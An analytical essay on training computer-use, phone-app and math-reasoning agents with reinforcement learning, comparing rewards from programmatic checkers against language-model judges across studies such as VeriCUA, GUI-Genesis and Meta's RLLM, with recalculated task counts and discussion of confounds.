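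Voting helped less than four independent opinions would. If the judge had a 61.7% chance of passing each real success on each vote, independently, all four votes would pass only about 14% of them. Recall was actually 51.1%, so the judge mostly gave the same verdict each time it saw the same rollout. Voting removed about 40% of the false positives and 17% of the correct passes. It filters out rollouts on which the judge's verdict varies, but it can't correct errors the judge makes every time.

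Another approach is to estimate how often the judge errs and adjust the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) treats the judge's verdict as a noisy signal of true success. Across three desktop benchmarks, including OSWorld, its corrected rewards beat the raw verdicts by 5.1 points on average. The paper used PPO rather than GRPO, and the gain might not carry over. The simplest correction subtracts the judge's false-positive rate from the reward and divides by a constant, and GRPO's normalization cancels both steps. To have an effect under GRPO, a correction would have to treat rollouts of the same task differently.

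In the same set of experiments, Yang and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt that generates tasks, and the agent's success rate fell from 27.2% to 22.3%, a larger drop than they got from either of the other judges in the table. If a study trained its checker arm and its judge arm on different tasks, a task effect of this size could easily hide the effect of the reward.

### A judge that can open the file

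More screenshots can't help if the evidence never appeared on the screen. An agent may edit a document without saving it, or change a setting in a window that it then closes. The VeriCUA team built a judge that can go and look. It has two parts, which they call the Judge and the Probe:

1. The Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It writes a few concrete checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
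2. If every check is satisfied, the verdict is success. If any is violated, it is failure. In either case the process stops there.
3. Otherwise, the Judge sends the unresolved checks to the Probe, a larger model that operates the computer in the state the agent left behind. The Probe can open menus and scroll, for up to 15 steps, but its instructions forbid it to change anything.
4. The Probe returns its findings with screenshots, and the Judge updates its checks. It can call the Probe twice at most.

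If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, one slide without notes is enough to show that the task failed. A good Judge therefore has the Probe look for one, while a poor Judge requests a comparison of all the slides, which uses up the available steps. The wording of a check also matters. In a task about turning off LibreOffice's Presenter Console, the Probe found the setting in two steps when the check included its location, but stopped looking after nine steps when it didn't.

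The Probe stays fixed while the Judge learns. The team first fine-tuned the Judge, a model with 4 billion parameters in the main version, on about 1,270 examples from a larger model, Kimi-K2.6. They kept only examples whose verdict matched the result of OSWorld's script. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on further OSWorld rollouts, again using the script's result as the right answer:

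| Judge's verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| No usable verdict | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine how sure the Judge should be before it answers without probing. If it has a probability $p$ of being right from the screenshots alone, answering at once earns $p - 0.7(1 - p) = 1.7p - 0.7$ on average. If probing would make it certain, probing earns 0.7, so it should probe when $p$ is below about 0.82. If probing would only make it 90% sure, the threshold falls to about 0.76.

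The team measured how often the judges' verdicts matched the script's on 414 OSWorld rollouts. The untrained 4B Judge, prompted and working with the same Probe, agreed 73.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 79.4% after fine-tuning and 82.0% after reinforcement learning. But GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, reached 81.9% in the same setup without such training. The paper's abstract reports a much wider lead for the trained Judge over GPT-5.4, but that lead is an average over three benchmarks, and almost all of it comes from the phone and web tasks. On OSWorld, training mainly brought a small model up to the level of a large one, at less than half the Probe cost.

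### The agent experiment, counted in tasks

The agent experiment in *VeriCUA* is cleaner than most of the comparisons covered so far because only the judge differed between arms. Every arm started from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking and used the same 206 single-application tasks from OSWorld, number of rollouts and training settings. The team then tested each agent on the training tasks and on 74 multi-application tasks it hadn't trained on, measuring success by Pass@4.

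Converted from percentages to tasks, the results are:

| Reward | All 280 tasks | 206 training tasks | 74 multi-application tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 123 (43.93%) | 110 | 13 (17.57%) |
| ZeroGUI's judge | 127 (45.36%) | 112 | 15 (20.27%) |
| Prompted judge | 128 (45.71%) | 113 | 15 (20.27%) |
| Trained judge | 132 (47.14%) | 115 | 17 (22.97%) |

The abstract reports that the trained judge's reward raises task success by 3.21 points overall (nine tasks) and 5.40 points on the held-out set (four tasks). These gains are relative to the agent before training, so they mostly measure the benefit of training at all. The comparison with the prompted judge isolates the effect of training the judge, and there the gain is four tasks overall and two on the held-out set. The paper mentions no repeated training runs, and differences this small may be due to chance.

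Pass@4 also adds some uncertainty. In ZeroGUI, training on generated tasks raised Pass@4 by 2.3 points, but the average success rate rose by only 0.5 points and the number of tasks the agent solved on every attempt fell. The same could have happened here, but we can't tell because the paper gives only Pass@4 for the agents. Either the success rate of a single run or the mean of three runs would have helped, and *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which also trains agents on OSWorld tasks, reports both.

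VeriCUA's ZeroGUI baseline is also weaker than the original. ZeroGUI used a judge with 32 billion parameters and required four unanimous votes, while VeriCUA's baseline used a 4-billion-parameter model and took the majority of four votes. VeriCUA's own Judge started from the same small model, which makes the comparison of methods fairer, and a caption in ZeroGUI does describe the vote as a majority. But majority voting is more lenient, and ZeroGUI found leniency harmful. The one-task gap between this baseline and the prompted judge is therefore weak evidence about ZeroGUI's actual judge.

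In the agent experiment's run with the trained judge, the Judge tried to use the Probe in only 4.28% of its decisions and relied on screenshots alone for the rest. It therefore rarely made the tens of calls that a full verification can take. This makes the experiment better evidence about training a judge than about letting it interact with the app.

The logs from these runs are also relevant to ZeroGUI's claim about false positives. The trained judge agreed with the scripts on 81.4% of verdicts, compared with 77.8% for the prompted judge, and ZeroGUI highlights a fall in the false-negative rate from 10.0% to 4.6%. It doesn't report false positives, but we can calculate a lower bound. The trained judge disagreed with the scripts on 18.6% of verdicts. At most 4.6 points of that were missed successes and another 0.4 points were unresolved verdicts, so at least 13.6% of its verdicts, or about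 one in seven, were false positives.

For the prompted judge, the same calculation gives at least 10.3%. Training the judge therefore increased its false positives if the paper's false-negative rate is a share of all verdicts, and left them roughly level if it is a share of the successful rollouts. Either way, the improvement came mostly from catching more successes, which Yang and colleagues found to be the less valuable kind of improvement. That might be why the trained judge agreed with the scripts noticeably more often but produced an agent that solved only four more tasks.

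The effect of the false positives depends on how they are distributed across groups of attempts. The untrained agent failed 96 of the 206 training tasks in all four test attempts, so it must often have produced groups of eight failures. If the judge passes each failure independently with a probability of 13.6%, about 69% of these groups contain at least one false positive and push the agent toward a failure. If the judge tends to pass either all eight or none, the group has no effect. An overall agreement rate can't distinguish the two cases, but the share of all-failure groups with mixed verdicts could, and it can be calculated from the existing logs.

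### Held out from the agent or from the judge

OSWorld has no training set, so researchers who want to train on its tasks have to split the benchmark. *ComputerSD* (2026) trains agents on 222 of the tasks and reserves 139 Chrome and multi-application tasks for testing. *ENVS* (2026) trains on 86 tasks from its 300-task test pool, discloses this overlap, and reports results on the other 214 separately. One split is enough when only the agent learns from the tasks, but in *VeriCUA* two models learn from OSWorld, so each needs its own held-out set.

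The Judge's reinforcement learning used 280 OSWorld tasks, and the agent's 206 training tasks and 74 held-out tasks also total 280. The paper never says that these are the same tasks, but they probably are. The team limited its OSWorld tests to tasks that need neither network access nor Google Drive, and a second, different set of exactly 280 is unlikely. The paper does say that the Judge's training data was disjoint from the evaluation, but this refers to traces and trajectories, which are attempts at tasks, so the Judge could still have trained on other attempts at the evaluation tasks.

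Suppose the overlap is real, and take an OSWorld task that asks the agent to copy prepared remarks into the notes of a presentation, where some slides are already done. Here is how the task could pass through both rounds of training:

1. Four different agents attempt the task while the Judge is learning. After each attempt, the Judge gives a verdict and then gets a reward that depends on the script's result.
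2. The Judge learns what goes wrong on this task. For example, the agents may often skip the last slide, or forget to save the file.
3. Later, the agent trains on the same task with the Judge's reward. The Judge already knows to look at the last slide.

The resulting reward is more accurate than it would be on a task the Judge had never seen. One of the four agents in step 1 was Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which was also the starting model for the agent in step 3, so the Judge may also have learned this model's typical mistakes.

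The agent never trained on the 74 multi-application tasks, so the Judge never graded it on them during training, and anything the Judge had memorized about them had no direct way to reach the agent. The trained-judge agent solved two more of these tasks than the prompted-judge agent, and that gain reflects generalization by the agent if it isn't noise. However, the tasks were held out only from the agent. The Judge had probably learned from the script results for these 74 tasks as well as for the 206 tasks that the agent trained on.

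This matters most to developers without scripts, whose tasks would be new to any judge they used. The best evidence on how a judge handles new tasks is the team's test on two benchmarks the Judge hadn't trained on, one of phone tasks and one of web tasks. Training raised the 4B Judge's agreement over the prompted version by 8.3 points on OSWorld, 4.0 points on the phone tasks and 1.3 points on the web tasks. At least some of what it learned is general, because the phone and web gains can't come from familiar tasks. The larger gain on OSWorld could come from familiar tasks or just from familiar software, and these results don't separate the two.

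Splitting the tasks into three sets would remove the overlap. The Judge would learn from the scripts on the first set, the agent would train with the Judge's rewards on the second, and the scripts would grade the agent on the third. With only 280 tasks, each set would be small, though the second could use generated tasks because it needs no scripts. An easier check would be to train an agent with GPT-5.4 as the judge, since GPT-5.4 matches the trained Judge's agreement on OSWorld and wasn't trained on the script results in this study. If that agent also solved about 132 tasks, the overlap probably didn't matter much.

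The overlap affects only one of the three judged arms, the one with the trained judge. The prompted judge and the ZeroGUI baseline were not trained on OSWorld's scripts, so the overlap did not affect their gains of five and four tasks over the untrained agent. It is unclear how much of the trained judge's further lead of four tasks would remain on tasks that were new to the judge.

### The missing programmatic arm

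An agent trained directly on the scripts' results is the obvious arm to add to this experiment. All 206 training tasks have scripts, and VeriCUA obtained its 81.4% and 77.8% agreement figures by comparing the Judge's verdicts with the scripts' results throughout two of the agent training runs. The programmatic reward was therefore available in those runs, but only the judged reward trained the agent. The extra arm would have required one more training run and no judge.

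Without an arm trained on the scripts, we can't tell whether the four-task difference between the two judges is a large or small part of what a better reward can achieve. Training with the trained judge raised the number of tasks solved from 123 to 132. If an agent trained on the scripts had solved 133, the judge's 18.6% error rate would have reduced the gain by only one task. If that agent had solved 145, training with the judge would have missed 13 of the 22 tasks it could have gained, and better judges would be well worth the effort.

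The comparison would have been most informative on the 74 held-out tasks, where neither agent would have practiced with the scripts used for grading. On the 206 training tasks, the programmatic arm would have practiced with the same scripts that later graded it, including any quirks in them. The trained judge's arm would have shared some of this advantage because the judge also learned from the scripts.

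The scripts might not have won. Groups in which all eight attempts failed must have been common on the 96 tasks mentioned above, and the scripts, like the unit tests in SWE-RM, give no signal for such groups. A judge that passes some of those failures could still help if it passes the better attempts. The experiment would therefore have needed to record how many groups in the programmatic arm produced an update.

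ZeroGUI's generated tasks have no grading scripts, because the method was designed to avoid writing them, so Yang and colleagues couldn't have run an arm with programmatic rewards in the first stage. They could have run one in the second stage, since the test tasks have scripts. Training on the test's own grader would have made the score worthless as a benchmark result, but the comparison would still have been a useful diagnostic, because both arms would have trained on the same tasks and differed only in the grader.

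Other work shows that agents of this size can learn from programmatic rewards on desktop tasks. *CUA-Lite* (2026), an open platform for training computer-use agents, trained a 4B agent with GRPO on 814 generated LibreOffice tasks that come with checks. The agent's score on OSWorld's 117 LibreOffice tasks rose from 32.8 to 38.6. This 5.8-point gain can't serve as the missing programmatic-reward arm for comparison with the 3.2-point gain from a judge, because the starting model, training tasks, test tasks and measure all differ. The CUA-Lite team had also tried GRPO on another set of desktop tasks, and that didn't raise the held-out score at all. Changing the training tasks alone can therefore change the gain by more than the 2.6 points that separate the two studies.

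## Synthetic apps with checks against live apps with a judge: GUI-Genesis

Cao, Ran and colleagues had to build new apps to train an agent with a programmatic reward, because no script can read the data of the live WeChat mini-apps they worked with. For *GUI-GENESIS* (February 2026), they had a language model rebuild each task as a small web app with a checker in its code. They trained one agent in these synthetic apps with the checker's reward and another in the live apps with a judge's reward. Their abstract reports that the first agent did 3.27% better on real tasks, a relative gain that amounts to two tasks out of 149. The result of a third agent, trained in the synthetic apps with a judge's reward, suggests that only one of those two extra tasks was due to the difference in reward.

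### Why the live apps need a judge

Many commercial apps are as closed as WeChat's. According to *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated phone apps, this is why benchmarks that check an app's state mostly use system and open-source apps. Live apps are also hard to reset, because news feeds keep changing and nobody can undo payments and deletions (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *ScaleWoB*). This is a problem under any reward, because GRPO compares rollouts that should all start from the same state.

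The remaining option is a judge, and judges make many mistakes on such tasks. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a paper on training agents to recover from their own mistakes, compared two judges with human experts on rollouts of 500 tasks. The voting judge from ZeroGUI agreed with the experts 76.6% of the time.

### Rebuilding a task as a web app

The synthesis of one app goes as follows:

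1. A multimodal coding model receives the task instruction and screenshots of an attempt in the live app. The attempt may have gone wrong, so the screenshots mainly show the model what the app should look like.
2. The model writes a detailed specification for a phone-sized website with a small Python server and made-up data. Text fields must accept any input, and every list must offer at least three to five plausible wrong options beside the right one.
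3. The model plans the files and writes them one at a time. The server code tracks the agent's progress and prints a reward between 0 and 1 to its own log, which the agent never sees. This code is the checker.
4. For the self-test, the model writes a script that opens the app in a browser and operates it. It also answers yes or no to the question of whether the code meets the requirements, including the reward rule.
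5. If the app fails, the model tries again, up to five times.

Cao and colleagues generated 1,118 apps this way, 969 for training and 149 as copies of the test tasks. About 27% passed on the first attempt, and 17% (about 194 apps) failed all five. The team kept the last version of each of these 194 apps so that the synthetic arms would have the same tasks as the live arm. That is good practice, but it means that one app in six may have had a broken page or checker.

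An app that passes can also have a bad checker, because the model tests its own work. Liu and colleagues generate similar apps for a benchmark. When their validation agent fails a task, human experts decide whether the agent or the app was at fault, and faulty apps go back for repair.

### Three arms and an empty cell

The study has two environments and two rewards, so four arms are possible. The table shows how many of the 149 held-out live tasks each agent completed, according to human graders. The untrained agent completed 55 (36.91%).

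| | Judge's reward | Checker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Live mini-apps | 61 (40.94%) | not possible |
| Synthetic apps | 62 (41.61%) | 63 (42.28%) |

The effect of the reward can be isolated by comparing the two agents trained in the synthetic apps, where the one with the checker completed one more task than the one with the judge. The effect of the environment can be isolated by comparing the two agents trained with a judge. The one trained in the synthetic apps completed one more task than the one trained in the live apps. The 3.27% in the abstract comes from comparing the synthetic apps with a checker to the live apps with a judge, so it mixes the two effects.

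The abstract also reports a 14.54% improvement over the untrained agent, or eight tasks. The agent trained in the live apps gained six of those eight, so most of the improvement came from training itself.

The one-task gap between the synthetic arms is too small to confirm that a program's feedback is a more reliable signal than a judge's, as Cao and colleagues think it does. The program's feedback might be more reliable, but even the two-task gap in the abstract is weak evidence. Suppose the two agents disagreed on only two tasks and the checker's agent won both. If the agents were equally good, one of them would win both tasks half the time. If they disagreed on more tasks, a net lead of two would be even less surprising.

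Training noise adds to this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, trained phone agents with three seeds per condition and tested each on 155 tasks, almost the same number as here. The standard deviation between seeds was about one point, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, or two tasks. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, and the study's simulated apps are probably more predictable than live ones.

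The results do support the more modest claim that synthetic apps can substitute for live ones in training. Both agents trained in synthetic apps improved on live tasks they had never practiced, by at least as much as the agent trained in live apps.

### How much the environment can matter

The environment effect here was only one task, but that could be the net result of larger effects in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues measured such effects directly in *MobileGym* (2026), a simulator of everyday phone apps whose state a program can read. They kept the tasks and goal checks fixed, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent in reduced versions of the apps, and tested it in the full versions.

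They cite GUI-Genesis as an example of two kinds of reduction. Its lists hold only a few made-up records, and its apps implement only the logic that the task needs. In their own experiment, these reductions had opposite effects:

| Training environment | Success in the full apps | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full apps | 51.61% | – |
| No unrelated records | 47.96% | −3.66 |
| At most one unrelated record per list | 47.31% | −4.30 |
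| At most two unrelated records per list | 49.68% | −1.93 |
| Unneeded features removed | 56.13% | +4.52 |

All of these differences are larger than the 1.3 points between GUI-Genesis's checker arm and its live arm. An agent that trains on short lists later has to handle long ones. Removing features helped because, in the full apps, some successful rollouts visited screens that the task didn't need. These rollouts were longer, so they had more weight in the update, which reinforced the unnecessary steps and hurt the agent's performance on other tasks. When Wang and colleagues gave every rollout equal weight in a follow-up experiment, training on the full apps worked better. The value of a simplified environment can therefore depend on how the optimizer weights rollouts, and a study that changes both the environment and the reward can't separate the environment's effect from the reward's.

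### Filling the empty cell

Training an agent in live apps with a checker would show whether the checker's advantage is the same outside the synthetic apps. The advantage could be larger in live apps, since pop-ups and loading screens give a judge more chances to make mistakes. This setup isn't possible in WeChat's mini-apps, but it is possible where a script can read the app's state.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GSAR*, trained agents in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of Android apps with rule-based checks. They used the same starting model, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, and the same 42 tasks, with rewards from either the benchmark's rules or a judge. On the full benchmark, success rose from 26.7% before training to 30.2% with the judge and 32.8% with the rules. These percentages are consistent with 31, 35 and 38 tasks solved out of 116.

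The checker arm leads by three tasks, the same direction as in GUI-Genesis. The test includes the 42 training tasks, and the rules that rewarded the checker arm also define success in the benchmark, which favors that arm. But the judge was unusually well informed. For each task it had a screenshot of the correct final state with the relevant elements marked, and its verdicts matched the rules on 92.1% of more than 300 recorded rollouts. Without the reference screenshot, the same model's accuracy was 76.8%. A judge for live mini-apps would usually have no such reference, so the checker's lead there might well be wider.

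### Three measures of success

Cao and colleagues also graded all four agents on the synthetic copies of the 149 test tasks, once with a judge and once with the checkers. The table converts their percentages to numbers of tasks.

| Agent | Humans, live apps | Checker, synthetic copies | Judge, synthetic copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55 | 58 | 95 |
| Live apps, judge's reward | 61 | 66 | 95 |
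| Synthetic apps, judge's reward | 62 | 71 | 104 |
| Synthetic apps, checker's reward | 63 | 73 | 107 |

The judge is by far the most lenient grader. It passed the untrained agent on 95 tasks and the checkers passed it on 58, so if both graded the same rollouts, the judge accepted at least 37 that the checkers rejected. It also gave the untrained and live-trained agents the same score, 63.76%, although the checkers counted eight more successes for the live-trained agent and the human graders counted six more.

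The judge and the checkers both graded the synthetic copies, so the different environments can't explain their disagreement. They may disagree because the judge had already passed many of the untrained agent's near misses. If the untrained agent booked a ride with the wrong stop and the trained agent got the stop right, the judge would pass both, and its scores would show no progress.

The human scores are harder to compare with the others, because the humans graded live apps. Cao and colleagues say the human and checker scores show highly consistent trends, and both rank the four agents in the same order. But the checkers' count is higher than the humans' by three tasks for the untrained agent, five for the live-trained agent, and nine and ten for the agents trained in synthetic apps. The checker-trained agent gained 15 tasks over the untrained agent on the copies, but only eight on the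 live apps.

The synthetic arms probably learned, in part, how to use synthetic apps. The same pipeline generated the training apps and the test copies, so those two agents were tested on a familiar kind of app. The checker-trained agent's lead over the live-trained agent would have been seven tasks by the checkers' scores alone and 12 by the judge's. Cao and colleagues rightly based their headline on the human grades. Human grades for some of the synthetic copies would have shown how much of the remaining gap came from the checkers and how much from the apps.

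### Where the $28,000 goes

The largest benefit Cao and colleagues report is a saving of over $28,000 per epoch. They define an epoch as 1,000 tasks with 12 rollouts each and count the costs of renting cloud phones and calling the judge.

Almost none of this is the cost of the judge. One verdict costs about half a cent, or $60 for 12,000 rollouts. A phone costs $0.17 per minute, and an average live rollout takes 13.6 minutes, which comes to about $2.32 per rollout and $27,800 per epoch. The paper's figures for one training step give the same picture:

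| Arm | Cost per training step | Time per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Live apps, judge's reward | $240 | 13.6 minutes |
| Synthetic apps, judge's reward | $0.50 | 6.2 minutes |
| Synthetic apps, checker's reward | $0 | 6.1 minutes |

Moving from live to synthetic apps saves $239.50 per step, and replacing the judge with a checker saves the remaining 50 cents. A developer who built the synthetic apps but kept the judge would get nearly all of the saving. Generating the apps is a one-time cost of $302.12, or about 27 cents per app. If the arms had equal budgets instead of equal rollouts, the synthetic arms could have had far more rollouts than the live arm.

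The speed gain also comes from the environment. A tap or swipe takes 4.81 seconds in a live app and 0.42 seconds in a synthetic one, but a whole rollout is only a little over twice as fast in the synthetic app, because the agent's computation takes time in both. The judge adds about eight seconds per rollout.

A checker isn't always faster than a judge. In the AndroidWorld experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured 2,755 seconds of rollout time per training step with the rules and 2,342 with the judge. The rules and the judge both graded the agent after every action, but the rules had to query the phone each time, which took longer than running the judge.

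### What a checker does to the task

Hu and colleagues consider code-based rewards well suited to graphical interfaces as long as the objective can be stated in terms of observable evidence, such as a form's contents or a database change. Some requests are easy to state this way, but others have to be rewritten first, so building a checker can change what the agent has to do.

Suppose, for example, that a user wants to know how much they spent in an app last year. In GUI-Genesis, the specification for such tasks ends the flow on the page that displays the result, so the checker can reward the agent for reaching the page without testing whether it would read and report the right number. Liu and colleagues do check the answer, but they require it in a fixed data format that code can compare with the correct value. The best agent they tested solved 50% of tasks without such an answer and 30%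 of tasks with one. They suggest that the tasks with answers may be harder. Two smaller models couldn't produce valid answers in the required format in preliminary trials, so the team tested them only on tasks without answers.

The author of the checker also decides which routes to the goal count. Wang and colleagues tested an extreme version, a checker that rewards only rollouts that follow one reference path. It lowered success by 10.5 points compared with a checker that accepts any route to the goal. In one group of eight rollouts, seven agents deleted an alarm correctly, but only one used the long press in the reference path. It got an advantage of +2.48, while the six that used the edit menu got −0.35, the same as the one failure. (Their trainer calculates the standard deviation slightly differently from the earlier examples.) Both rewards in this comparison were programmatic, and the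 gap between them is several times larger than any gap between checker and judge in GUI-Genesis.

The task itself also doesn't determine how to award partial credit. One GUI-Genesis task is to check tomorrow's weather in the city of Lvliang. The specification awards 0.3 for entering or selecting the city, 0.6 for opening its page and 1.0 for reaching tomorrow's forecast. The code that the model then wrote awards 1.0 as soon as the agent opens the city's page, with a comment that the page will show tomorrow's weather. This removes the 0.6 stage, and the agent no longer has to do anything about the date.

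These weights directly affect training. Suppose none of eight rollouts reaches the forecast, but two enter the city and one opens the city's page, while the other five earn nothing. A pass/fail reward would produce no update. The table shows the GRPO advantages under the specification's weights and under other weights an author could just as easily have chosen.

| Progress | Rollouts | Specified weights: reward → advantage | Alternative weights: reward → advantage |
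|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 → −0.71 | 0 → −0.77 |
| Entered the city | 2 | 0.3 → +0.71 | 0.6 → +1.18 |
| Opened its page | 1 | 0.6 → +2.12 | 0.7 → +1.50 |

With the specified weights, opening the page earns three times the advantage of entering the city, but with the alternative weights it earns only about a quarter more.

The cleanest comparison in the study is also confounded, because in the synthetic apps the checker gave partial credit and the judge gave only a pass or a fail. The two arms therefore differed both in who graded the rollouts and in how finely. Cao and colleagues compared the two graders on 2,000 final states, half of which the judge had passed. About three quarters of the states that the judge failed had checker scores between 0 and 0.6. They see this spread as a benefit, because the agent can learn from attempts that got partway. If so, the checker's one-task lead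 could come from partial credit rather than more accurate grading. An additional arm could separate these explanations, either by rounding every checker score below 1.0 down to zero or by asking the judge for a score instead of a pass or a fail.

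## Exact-answer checks against judges in question answering and search

When a question has a known answer, a checker and a judge can grade the same attempt. The checker compares the final answer with the reference answer by rule, and the judge assesses whether the two mean the same thing. A clean comparison is fairly easy because researchers don't have to rebuild the environment for the checker, as Cao and colleagues did for GUI-Genesis. The arms still often use different questions, because a checker can grade only some kinds of answer and researchers tend to drop questions with other kinds.

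The mathematics experiments below are single-turn, meaning the model writes one solution without tools and gets a reward for it. The search experiments train agents that query a search engine, read the results and may search again before answering.

### Meta's RLLM: two sets of problems, three kinds of reward

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, present RLLM, Meta's name for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with three kinds of reward:

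- **Checker:** math-verify, a program that parses the final answer and the reference answer as formulas and tests whether they are equal.
- **Scalar reward model:** Skywork-Reward-V2, which learned from human preferences between answers and outputs a number without any written reasoning. It doesn't see the reference answer.
- **Judge:** Qwen3-32B, which reasons in text before it gives a score. The team trained one version that sees the reference answer and one that doesn't.

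The training problems came from OpenMathReasoning, a public collection. The team labeled a problem easy to verify if math-verify could validate its final answer, and hard to verify otherwise. It sampled 3,000 of each. Every arm used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and at most 1,000 training steps. The test was five mathematics competitions with easily checked answers, on which the untrained model averaged 35.20%.

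| Reward | Sees the reference | Trained on easy-to-verify problems | Trained on hard-to-verify problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | no | 37.33% | 35.96% |
| Judge | no | 41.18% | 43.41% |
| math-verify | yes | 39.63% | 35.67% |
| Judge | yes | 40.87% | 43.24% |

Aggarwal and colleagues emphasize that the judge without references, on hard-to-verify problems, beat math-verify with references on easy-to-verify ones, by 43.41% to 39.63%. That is a gap of 3.78 points between two arms that differ in the reward, the problems and the access to references. The table allows us to change one thing at a time:

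1. Replacing math-verify with the judge on the same easy-to-verify problems adds 1.24 points.
2. Switching that judge to the hard-to-verify problems adds 2.37 points.
3. Taking away the reference answers adds 0.17 points.

Only about a third of the gap comes from the judge grading the same problems, though one competition, HMMT 2024, strongly affects this split. Several of its scores are exactly 23.30, 26.70, 30.00 or 33.30, which look like results from single attempts at 30 problems, not the averages over 16 attempts that the paper describes. Without that competition, the first step adds 1.77 points and the second adds 1.93.

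The largest difference in the table is on the hard-to-verify problems, where the judge with references leads math-verify by 7.57 points. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a web summary of the work, highlights the particularly large gains on such problems, which the team put in this set because math-verify couldn't validate their answers. If math-verify rejects all eight solutions to a problem, right or wrong, the group produces no update, and the math-verify agent ended up only half a point above the untrained model. The gap shows that an agent learns little from a checker that can't grade its problems, but it doesn't tell us much about checkers that can grade them.

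### How much depends on the judge

The second step, from easy-to-verify to hard-to-verify problems, also has a confound. The judge was trained on 18,774 solutions to hard-to-verify problems from OpenMathReasoning and one other collection. Qwen3-1.7B, the model the judge would later be used to train, wrote the solutions, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B labeled them. The judge had therefore specialized in the kind of problem that makes up the second set, and may have seen some of the same problems. With Qwen3-32B as a judge without this training, the agent scored 41.16% on the hard-to-verify problems, about two points less than with the trained judge. The paper gives no matching figure for the easy-to-verify problems, so part of the 2.37 points could come from the judge's specialization.

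The solutions used to train the judge also mattered. In the arms without references, a judge trained on Qwen3-1.7B's own solutions led to 43.41%. Judges trained on another model's solutions led to 41.08% and 40.41%, slightly worse than the untrained judge's 41.88%. These gaps of 2.33 and 3.00 points between trained judges are larger than the 1.24 points between math-verify and the judge on the same problems, so a study with another judge could have found that math-verify was just as good.

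The comparison with scalar reward models also depends on the judge. On hard-to-verify problems, the 32-billion-parameter judge beat the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 by more than seven points. When the team instead used Llama-3.1-8B, the model Skywork is based on, as a prompted judge, the agent scored 35.67%, compared with 35.96% for Skywork. With size and model family matched, written reasoning made no visible difference.

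Sixteen attempts per problem reduce the noise in testing, but each arm apparently had only one training run. The judge that sees the reference was about ten percentage points more accurate on held-out solutions than the one that doesn't, but the agents trained with them differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, and the less accurate judge produced the better agent. Either judge accuracy matters little in this range or the experiment can't detect its effect, which suggests caution about small gaps.

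### What a filter for checkable answers removes

Hard-to-verify problems differ from other problems in more than their formatting, so a filter that keeps only problems a checker can grade changes several properties of the training set at once.

The most obvious confounds are the format and length of the answer. Most answers in DeepScaleR, a widely used collection of competition problems, are numbers or short expressions under ten tokens long. Aggarwal and colleagues built the Principia Collection, a contrasting set of 248,748 problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. Programs have trouble checking these answers because the same object can be written correctly in many ways. In one of their examples, math-verify rejected a correct formula that used $m$ as the product index where the reference used $n$.

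Filtering questions with a rule-based checker can also change the mix of subjects and difficulty. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the recall of rule-based checkers, which is the share of correct answers they accept. Recall fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, a challenging mathematics collection, and the checker used for training had a recall of only 47% on a general science collection. Recall also fell as the models that wrote the answers became stronger, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the complex questions that only strong models can solve. A filter based on such a checker would tend to remove science questions and the hardest mathematics questions.

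Aggarwal and colleagues tested the effect of answer format alone. They generated questions on the same subjects in three formats and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each. Averaged over all their benchmarks, the models scored 31.80% after training on mathematical objects, 31.19% after numerical answers and 25.15% after multiple choice. The first two had similar averages but different strengths. On the 2024 AIME, which has numerical answers, the model trained on numerical answers scored 26.98% and the one trained on mathematical objects scored 22.71%. On problems that require mathematical objects, they scored 27.34% and 29.66% respectively. If a study gives numerical problems to the checker arm and formulas to the judge arm, we should expect differences like these even if both graders are perfect.

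Some developers rewrite questions as multiple choice so that code can grade them, which keeps the subject but makes the questions easier. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from questions whose answers are mathematical objects, OpenAI o3's score fell from 69.10% to 62.90% and Qwen3-235B's fell from 69.33% to 55.58%.

They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepScaleR and on the Principia Collection with different graders, which allows the same split as before:

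| Experiment | Checker, easily checked problems | Judge, same problems | Judge, hard-to-check problems | Gain from judge | Gain from problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, two halves of OpenMathReasoning | 39.63% | 40.87% | 43.24% | +1.24 | +2.37 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DeepScaleR and Principia | 28.67% | 30.45% | 31.80% | +1.78 | +1.35 |

In the second experiment, the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which had also written the Principia problems and their reference answers. Training with a smaller judge, general-verifier, worked well on DeepScaleR (29.93%) but led to 9.54% on Principia, below the untrained model's 13.31%. Yet general-verifier had agreed with human graders on 83% of a set of disputed answers. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether training on hard-to-check problems helps.

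### When a wider pool is the benefit

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training problems, 600 with numerical answers that a checker can read and 400 with formulas that it can't. The test has 60 numerical questions and 40 formula questions. Suppose also that the judge and the checker give identical rewards on numerical problems, and that all arms make the same number of rollouts. Invented results could look like this:

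| Training | Numerical questions solved | Formula questions solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Checker, 600 numerical problems | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| Judge, the same 600 problems | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| Judge, all 1,000 problems | 40 | 20 | 60 |

A study with only the second and fourth rows would report a six-point win for the judge. The third row shows that this gain came entirely from the extra problems, not from the judge's grading. The result also depends on the test, because on numerical questions alone the checker arm would win by two points.

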